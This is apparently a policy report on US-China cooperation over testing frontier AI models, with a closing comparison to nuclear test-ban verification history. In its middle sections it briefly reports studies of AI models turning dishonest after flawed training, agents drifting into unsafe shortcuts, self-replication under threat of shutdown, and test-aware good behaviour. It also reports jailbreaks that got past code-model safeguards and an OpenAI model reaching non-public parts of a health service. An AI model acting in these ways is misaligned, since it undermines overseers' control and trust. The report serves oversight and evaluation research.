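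Official advice goes somewhat further than the rules. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, recommends that developers of open models work with the open-source community to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for preventing misuse. Another state body, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, launched an international version of its QiuSuo tests in July 2026. These cover language models, agents, robots and computing power, and the institute hopes other countries will recognise the results. But SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai*, an account from a European standards project in China, does not mention any tests for catastrophic risks.

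China still has no comprehensive AI law. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed one, along with giving the State Council the power to suspend the development or use of extremely dangerous systems. That power would be more relevant to a binding agreement than the current content rules, because Beijing would need a legal way to stop a company that exceeded an agreed limit. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law.

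### What developers publish

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and gave an unusually detailed account of the model's hacking ability. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during its later training. It traced the improvement to security material in the training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. For the version it planned to publish, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

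It then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version trained on unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, while the filtered version solved 81.0%. Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model was still better at this than its predecessor.

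Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It argued that K3.1 Pro met this standard because the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The standard does constrain Moonshot, but it loosens whenever another company releases a model that is better at hacking. An agreement would need a limit that stayed fixed, or that both governments changed together.

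Moonshot may also have had Chinese law in mind. A week earlier, the government had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on tools that use AI to find software flaws. Moonshot had presumably begun filtering its data before the proposal appeared, though it may have known about it in advance. Whatever its reasons, the company gave outsiders a figure they can dispute, which few of its competitors have done.

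When Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published nothing comparable. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American institute CAISI reported finding no results from the developer on cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, though Z.ai had reported results on coding. No leading Chinese company appears to have published tests for loss of control alongside a release. This fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai, where developers generally treated safety as complying with rules and few prioritized loss of control. Some companies may test more than they publish, but a foreign government can't take unpublished tests into account when deciding whether to trust them.

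### Do chip limits explain the gaps?

Several people told Graylin that American restrictions on chip exports make Chinese models less safe, because developers with too little computing power will test them less thoroughly. This argument has some merit. In the Kimi K3 exercise, UK AISI and CAISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) for each of ten attempts at one simulated attack. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it is expensive to run. Repeating such tests on every trial version of a model that size would add noticeably to a developer's costs.

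Many useful tests, however, need far less computing power. CAISI checked GLM-5.2's refusals with just 30 malicious requests, each a single message. Chinese developers also find computing power for tests that help them sell their models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports results from 14 evaluations of coding, science and office work, and describes a substantial increase in the computing power the company used for later training.

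Chip limits may therefore explain why a developer runs fewer long tests of agents, but they can't explain why it publishes no safety results. The people who complain about the limits also want the chips for other reasons. If Washington relaxed its restrictions, developers that see safety as a matter of compliance would probably use most of the extra computing power for training, unless a regulator told them otherwise.

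### Tests by Chinese institutes

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most extensive Chinese work on catastrophic risks. Its first report, published in July 2025, covered 18 models and seven areas, from cyberattacks to collusion between AI agents. Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests, according to the acknowledgements in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In the February 2026 update, also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models. Eight were Chinese, including models from Moonshot, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu, and the five foreign models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

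For cyberattacks, the researchers first gave the models puzzles that required breaking into a server to find hidden text. The models quickly solved easy and moderately difficult puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long plans. They typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their own mistakes. The laboratory also expanded PACEbench, its set of simulated attacks, to 32 environments. In an earlier round, none of the seven models tested got past real defences such as website firewalls. Kimi K3's later success on the British and American network suggests that these findings quickly became outdated, though that network had no active defences.

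Other experiments dealt with deception and control:

- **Dishonesty after flawed training.** Liu and colleagues trained models on data that included a small share of bad examples. A share of 1–5% was enough to make the models dishonest on unrelated subjects.
- **Persuasion.** They measured how far one model could shift another's opinions, then trained models to resist. The training reduced the shift by up to 62%.
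- **Drift in agents.** They studied agents that build up their own memories and tools, and found that these could lead to unsafe shortcuts. Reminding the agents to be safe gave only superficial protection.
- **Self-replication.** They examined whether models would copy themselves onto other machines without human supervision, in a new scenario where the models faced repeated threats of termination.

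Western institutes worry about much the same dangers. But the laboratory chose models already available by 31 January 2026, so its results came too late to influence their release. DeepSeek's models are also missing from the February list.

Concordia AI's platform monitors models from 15 developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing has produced another set of tests, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents as a way to evaluate and govern frontier risks.

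CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, has done its most relevant work on models that write code. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. Publishing such poor results is more informative than another statement of principle, because it shows that a state body can criticise leading Chinese companies over a frontier risk, at least when the risk is cyberattack.

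### Tests by foreign governments

CAISI has examined a series of Chinese open-weight models. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

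The GLM-5.2 assessment gives the fullest account of how CAISI works. The institute downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It then compared GLM-5.2 with American models, switching off their outer layer of safeguards for the capability tests.

GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's code that the institutes also used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test, whose tasks could not have leaked into the training data. The difference between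 Z.ai's assessment and CAISI's is a good argument for outside testing, even when a developer is acting in good faith.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, and none of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it. But it refused none of the ten practical exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

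British results are similar. The most capable models in AISI's evaluations have consistently been closed. On its 70 narrow cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In the joint test in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

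None of the three Chinese developers appears to have responded publicly to these findings. The closest to a response is Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI, which lists outside scrutiny as a benefit of open weights and mentions checking a developer's claims against a model's actual behaviour.

Chinese companies have reason to be wary of American tests. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy forum, proposes using such tests to set standards for trustworthy models. The standards would cover hijacking, hidden backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". The article adds that, on the evidence so far, no Chinese model would come close to passing. A developer that expects the results to be used against it has little incentive to help the testers.

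Tests of published weights are not cooperation in any case. CAISI did not need Z.ai's agreement to test its model, and dated its report three weeks after the model came out. Publishing the weights is not a concession to foreign evaluators either, since Graylin found that Chinese developers do it more for commercial than political reasons. Under a binding agreement, open weights would let foreign institutes check for themselves whether a Chinese model had exceeded a limit, but only after its release, when nobody could recall it.

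### Access before release

The test of Kimi K3 is the closest known case to foreign access before release. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their test results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. But the public could already use the model, and the institutes do not mention any special access. They wrote that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" had limited them to a few tests. AISI had also said that it would run its 70 cyber tests on K3 once the weights were public. Both details suggest that Moonshot gave the institutes little or no privileged access, though it may have given them some help.

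No public source records a Chinese developer giving a foreign government or independent evaluator access to an unreleased model. A company could have made such an arrangement privately, but it would have good reason to advertise it to foreign customers, and OpenAI's equivalent arrangement with the British and American institutes is public. On the available evidence, China has not reached degree 6 of the seven-point scale.

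Moonshot could try a modest version within its current release schedule. With both K3 and K3.1 Pro, the company allowed itself up to eleven days between launching the model and publishing the weights. It could invite foreign evaluators to test a model during that interval, and delay publishing the weights if they found a serious problem. The weights would stay on Moonshot's own servers during the tests, and the company would risk only a short delay. There is no sign that it has offered this.

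Beijing, however, may be moving to restrict foreign access to Chinese models. Graylin and colleagues note that in July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable models, including unreleased ones. Lab leaders in Shanghai said they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights, so the plan may be narrower than the reports implied, or officials may disagree about it. Under such controls, a developer might need permission before showing an unreleased model to a foreign institute. Early access would then be rarer but a much better signal, because the government as well as the company would have to approve it.

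## What have the US and Chinese governments agreed about testing?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they have not publicly agreed to anything on testing. On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. China has not confirmed this, and there is no public sign of an exchange.

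Such an exchange would be new and, unlike American tests of published Chinese models, would need Beijing's consent.

### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that government experts from both countries should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists US officials from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, and Chinese officials from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

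Each side explained its approach to AI safety and risk management. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, such as chip export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. The American statement does not mention evaluations, even though the Department of Commerce oversees the US testing institute.

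The choice of delegates may have limited what the meeting could achieve. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. That is slightly unfair, since China's science and industry ministries also attended, but they played a supporting role in a delegation led by the foreign ministry's department for North America.

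Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this understanding to the Geneva talks. That is plausible because Brookings describes military uses of AI as the focus in Geneva, but the American statement does not mention them, and the leaders might have agreed without the talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the dialogue modest.

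The Geneva channel then lapsed when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Xiao (2026) complained in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. For forecasters, this suggests that a dialogue can depend on the administration that started it.

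### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced it by then, but Bessent had already described the plan on television, saying the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The Next Web found no schedule, working group or signed text from the summit.

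Chinese experts were more specific about testing than either government. Around the time of the visit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI emergencies. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two countries to share methods for evaluating and red-teaming models. She insisted that the exchange be mutual and said China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US". Neither speaks for the government, but their proposals suggest that Chinese foreign policy scholars would support an exchange of methods.

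Bessent had thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months for them to start. In July, Reuters reported that he would lead the American side in September. Paul Triolo, the analyst who has written about the Shanghai AI Laboratory, expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

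Relations worsened before the talks. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

On 20 September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York, where Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The earlier Geneva talks took place outside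 those consultations, so the ministry did not count them.

Placing AI within trade talks helps because Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But the two men also have to negotiate tariffs and investment, so either government could suspend the AI talks over an unrelated dispute. Neither man's department tests models, so an exchange of test methods would need people from CAISI on the American side and probably from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the Chinese side. Neither government has said that its evaluators will take part.

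### The September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China issued its own account the next day. The two accounts are largely the same in substance but use different names for the technology.

| | American account | Chinese account |
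|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Testing of models | No known commitment | No known commitment |

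The American wording comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and most of the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short news flash. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, and describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

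In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people at almost everything, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as his preferred name for AI. He told the UN General Assembly that week that his government would use the new name in all its documents, and wrote afterwards that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). The White House listed the new term among the things the two sides had agreed, but Chinese officials have kept saying "AI".

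The choice of term hardly matters in a dialogue, since both sides know what they are discussing, but it could matter a great deal in a binding agreement. A limit on "super intelligence" in the researchers' sense might cover no model now in use, while a limit on "AI" in general would cover spam filters. Negotiators would therefore have to define the systems they meant. Triolo had hoped the first meeting would begin this work, but neither government has reported any progress on it.

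They also disagree about where the talks should lead. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. The ministry said it was willing to continue the exchanges but wanted the UN to be the main channel. The United States did not endorse a central role for the UN in Geneva, and its September announcement does not suggest that its position has changed.

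### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thinks it could become their first mechanism designed specifically for AI crises, and says it doesn't require them to trust each other first. But they have not made public:

- **What triggers an alert.** Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of "serious" ones. Neither government has defined either term.
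- **Who staffs it.** Neither has named an office, and it is unclear whether technical experts or diplomats would answer.
- **What the receiver must do.** It might have to reply, investigate, keep the information secret, or do nothing.

*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) identifies these gaps and describes an incident that shows why a definition would be hard to agree on. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have considered the incident too minor to report, while Beijing might have taken it for an American cyberattack. A quick explanation would be most useful in such a case.

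The example also shows that the system would need to include companies. OpenAI knew what had happened before any government did, so governments could only have warned each other after the company told them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector was missing from the plan. He thought the channel would be easy to set up but doubted that the governments would use it well. Their earlier hotlines have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

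Chinese negotiators seem to want firmer rules than Washington has described in public. In October, people close to them told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that they wanted the November round to settle which incidents each country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so. According to the account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What will the US and China discuss in November?), the channel must not remain a verbal promise.

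If that is Beijing's position, it is one of the more encouraging signs of 2026, because a duty to report with consequences for failure is close to a legal obligation. However, the sources are anonymous, and the article may have been partly meant to pressure the American side. A duty to report incidents also wouldn't limit what either country can build, so even a binding version might not meet the forecast target.

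### Bessent's statement on testing

Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the only known public statement by a senior official of either government that the two would cooperate on testing. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the Reuters account of the speech.

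Bessent expected future talks to include an exchange of best practices, but said the two sides had already agreed to the incident channel. Exchanging best practices means sharing methods, so neither country would have to reveal its test results. "Before their release" refers to when each country's own models would be tested, and does not mean that either country's evaluators would see the other's unreleased models.

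The value of an exchange would depend on what the two sides shared. Neither would learn much if the Network shared its general advice on automated evaluation and China shared CAICT's benchmarks, because both are already published. Sharing methods for testing agents' hacking ability, or for telling when a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test, would be far more useful but also more sensitive. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could delay even that.

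Neither China's public summary of the September agreement nor Yuyuan Tantian's account of the November agenda mentioned testing. The account did include a common system for grading AI risks, which would start by defining major risks and the kinds of model behaviour that amount to a serious loss of control. These definitions matter for testing because evaluators need to know what they are looking for. The two agendas could therefore fit together, with the governments first agreeing on the dangerous behaviours and then comparing how they test for them. They could also conflict if Beijing wanted to finish the definitions before discussing any methods.

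In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?), published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Abiri (2026) argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He points out that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. His proposal goes further than Bessent's because it concerns developers' duties as well as evaluators' methods. He thinks an idea that has become US policy stands in the way.

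### Was there a November round?

No public report appears to show that the dialogue met in November. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November, Abiri still described the next round as planned for that month. By early December, neither government seems to have named participants, published an agenda or reported exchanging test methods.

The most likely explanation is that the round was delayed. A short delay would mean little, especially as Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The officials may instead have met quietly, as Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump that month and could have discussed AI with his Chinese counterparts without calling it a round of the dialogue. But both governments had talked publicly about the New York exchange within four days, and would have had little reason to hide a second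 one. The Reuters report of Bessent's 20 November television interview about the trip's achievements does not mention testing either.

On the seven-point scale, the governments have promised degree 4, in which they exchange test methods or warnings about incidents. Both have promised to exchange incident warnings, but only the American side has said they will exchange test methods, and only as an expectation. There is no public evidence that they have done either. Their two official exchanges of views, in Geneva and New York, brought them into direct contact but did not amount to regular cooperation. On testing itself, China therefore remains at degree 3, and neither government has promised joint tests, access to unreleased models or limits with checks.

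### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as ruling out autonomy for "major military actions".

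The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is more general. According to this account, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention a military agreement or testing. Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a phrase the account uses only when reporting his words.

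Bessent's interview is the only known source for the understanding, and no joint text appears to have been published. He also described its scope in two ways. A rule that humans must take part in "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target, but a rule limited to "major" operations would not. He did not explain what human involvement means, which could be anything from planning an attack to approving one that a machine had planned.

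Legally, the understanding is at most a political commitment, so neither legislature has anything to ratify. It covers more than the Lima understanding, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but the evidence that both governments accept it is weaker. It concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not restrict the models that companies develop or require anyone to test them.

### American reluctance

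Trump has repeatedly doubted that rivals can jointly restrain themselves. After the Beijing summit he told Fox News that it was hard to talk about guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he added that he wanted some. In September he approved the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He and Xi both rejected calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development. He could easily accept a hotline and an exchange of testing advice, since neither would slow American companies, but he would find a binding limit much harder to accept.

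The US Department of Commerce also tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the restrictions as one of several threats to the fragile improvement in relations. After the summit, Bessent defended such controls and said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks.

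The meeting took place despite the new rules, so China was evidently willing to keep talking about AI while the US restricted Chinese access to chips. But the rules could still affect cooperation on testing. The Department of Commerce enforces the chip controls and also houses CAISI, the institute that would have to supply most of the American expertise. Chinese officials may hesitate to explain how they measure their best models to a department that is also trying to keep those models from catching up with American ones.

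## Did scientific exchange come before binding agreements in arms control?

Scientific exchange came two to twenty years before several well-known arms control agreements, but it rarely caused them. In the successful cases, political leaders wanted an agreement for their own reasons, and the scientists' work made it easier to write. Other exchanges led to no agreement, including the one most like AI testing, a study of how to verify the ban on biological weapons.

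Most of the evidence comes from nuclear testing, because governments argued for almost forty years over whether they could detect each other's explosions and repeatedly asked scientists for help.

### The Geneva experts and the partial test ban

By the mid-1950s radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing unpopular, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both discussing a ban. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, saying that a ban was a political matter, but agreed in May. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of efforts to monitor a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), the Soviets regarded the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

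The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's article for the CIA, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder, because they send out seismic waves much like those of an earthquake, and the experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear test. They settled on a British design with at least 160 monitoring posts on land and ten ships. Its designer believed it could identify 90% of earthquakes that were as strong as a five-kiloton explosion (5,000 tons of TNT).

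The meeting led Eisenhower to propose formal negotiations the next day and offer to stop testing for a year. But the technical agreement lasted only a few months. New American tests suggested that the system would work reliably only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a country could hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300.

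A second group of experts met in late 1959 to discuss these findings. The Soviet scientists refused to draw conclusions from the new American data, partly because the instruments differed from those agreed in 1958. They accepted Latter's theory but doubted that anyone could make it work. The group could not agree on a joint statement, so the Soviet, British and American delegations each wrote their own.

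Some of the American pessimism was mistaken. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero.

At an unofficial Pugwash conference in 1962, one of the meetings to which Gardels compares the Dialogues, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic recording stations in each other's countries. The Soviet government took up the proposal within months and offered three sites, but the Americans wanted at least seven. President Kennedy also wanted eight to ten visits a year to the sites of suspicious events, while Khrushchev would accept only two or three.

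The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise. In July 1963 they agreed to leave out underground tests, and negotiators took ten days to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no inspection system, because each side could watch for such tests with its own instruments. The American delegation had brought one seismologist to Moscow, but the Soviets said all of theirs were away. The National Security Archive (2003) notes that pressure on both sides to keep testing had shaped the treaty. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

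The treaty came five years after the Conference of Experts. The conference helped start the negotiations and showed which tests both sides could already monitor. The experts had failed to settle the question of underground tests, and the leaders reached agreement by leaving those tests out of the treaty.

### The seismologists' group and the 1996 treaty

On 22 July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva created an ad hoc group of seismologists, as the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement sur la quarante-quatrième session* (1996) records. Sweden had proposed this Group of Scientific Experts to make some progress while the superpowers disagreed about a full nuclear test ban. Its members designed a worldwide monitoring network and tried it out in three exercises, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Stations in many countries recorded seismic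 waves and sent the data to shared centres, where analysts combined the recordings to locate each event.

A 1994 network design for the third exercise used about 50 stations or clusters of instruments, far fewer than the experts had wanted in 1958, but Richards and Zavales expected it to detect much weaker events.

For most of this time, no treaty was in sight. The Reagan administration opposed a comprehensive ban in the 1980s, yet American seismologists stayed in the group. The treaty came twelve years after the 1984 exercise, so a forecaster would have been wrong to take the exercise as a sign that a ban was near. Johnson (2004) attributes the political momentum to the end of the Cold War in *The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. The UN General Assembly backed negotiations in December 1993, and they began the next month, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*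 (1996).

The negotiators had instructions to take the group's work into account, and they finished the treaty in under three years. In *The GSE Story*, a lecture at a conference on the treaty's science, Console (2025) presents the group as the origin of the treaty's monitoring system. Without the scientific exchange, the negotiators would have had to design a global monitoring network from scratch, though the exchange did not produce the decision to ban tests.

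Membership of the group did not reliably predict which countries would accept the ban. A Conference on Disarmament report from around the time of the second exercise lists experts from Pakistan, Egypt and Iran. Pakistan never signed the treaty, and Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified it. The treaty has not entered into force. It needs ratification by every country on a list of those that had nuclear reactors, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. A forecasting question that required the treaty to be legally binding on both the United States and China, as this report's target question requires of an AI agreement, would still be unresolved fifty years after the seismologists' group began.

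The signatures did matter in practice. Johnson (2013) reported in *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* that no country had conducted a nuclear test after signing. An AI agreement might similarly restrain both governments for years without meeting the forecast target.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They took 16 years to ratify it because they disagreed about how to measure an explosion's yield.

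The difficulty was that the same explosion causes stronger seismic waves in some kinds of rock than in others. Richards and Zavales give formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the size of the explosion in kilotons:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

By these formulas, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An American analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a lawful 150-kiloton Soviet test would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons and concluded that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty.

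In 1987 the American and Soviet governments asked specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to help break the deadlock, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. That December, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed that each country would let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions on site, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). Soviet scientists brought their instruments to Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk in September. In June 1990 the governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and for a related one on peaceful explosions. The 1974 treaty was ratified on 11 December, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

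This is the best example of exchange making a binding agreement possible, and it took only two years. But the two countries had agreed on the limit long before, and their leaders ordered the experiment specifically to make that limit enforceable. Cooperation therefore did not climb the seven-point scale one step at a time. The two rivals opened their most secret sites to each other, which is comparable to degree 6, after they had negotiated a limit.

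### China's path to the test ban

China joined the disarmament conference in 1980, four years after the seismologists' group began, and its experts appear to have joined the group only in the mid-1980s.

China's scientists soon had other foreign contacts. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a thesis based partly on interviews in China, describes talks with the US National Academy of Sciences that began in 1988. Eight Chinese experts attended the first meeting and 28 the third, in 1992, including senior figures from the nuclear weapons programme. In 1993 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, held a three-day seminar with Chinese weapons scientists on nuclear testing and the coming treaty negotiations.

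Official exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories started in 1995. By 1997 the laboratories had held five large workshops on verification technology and securing nuclear materials. The programme stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee alleged that Chinese spies had stolen American warhead designs and Congress sharply restricted foreigners' access to the American laboratories. Neither side seems to have ended it over problems with the technical work.

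China kept testing during the treaty negotiations, usually once or twice a year, and signed on 24 September 1996. The laboratory exchanges had begun only a year earlier and probably had little to do with the decision. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, attribute the decision largely to international pressure. Japan suspended part of its aid, China's Central Asian neighbours protested about the tests, and after France stopped in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Beijing announced a halt that July and said it was partly responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

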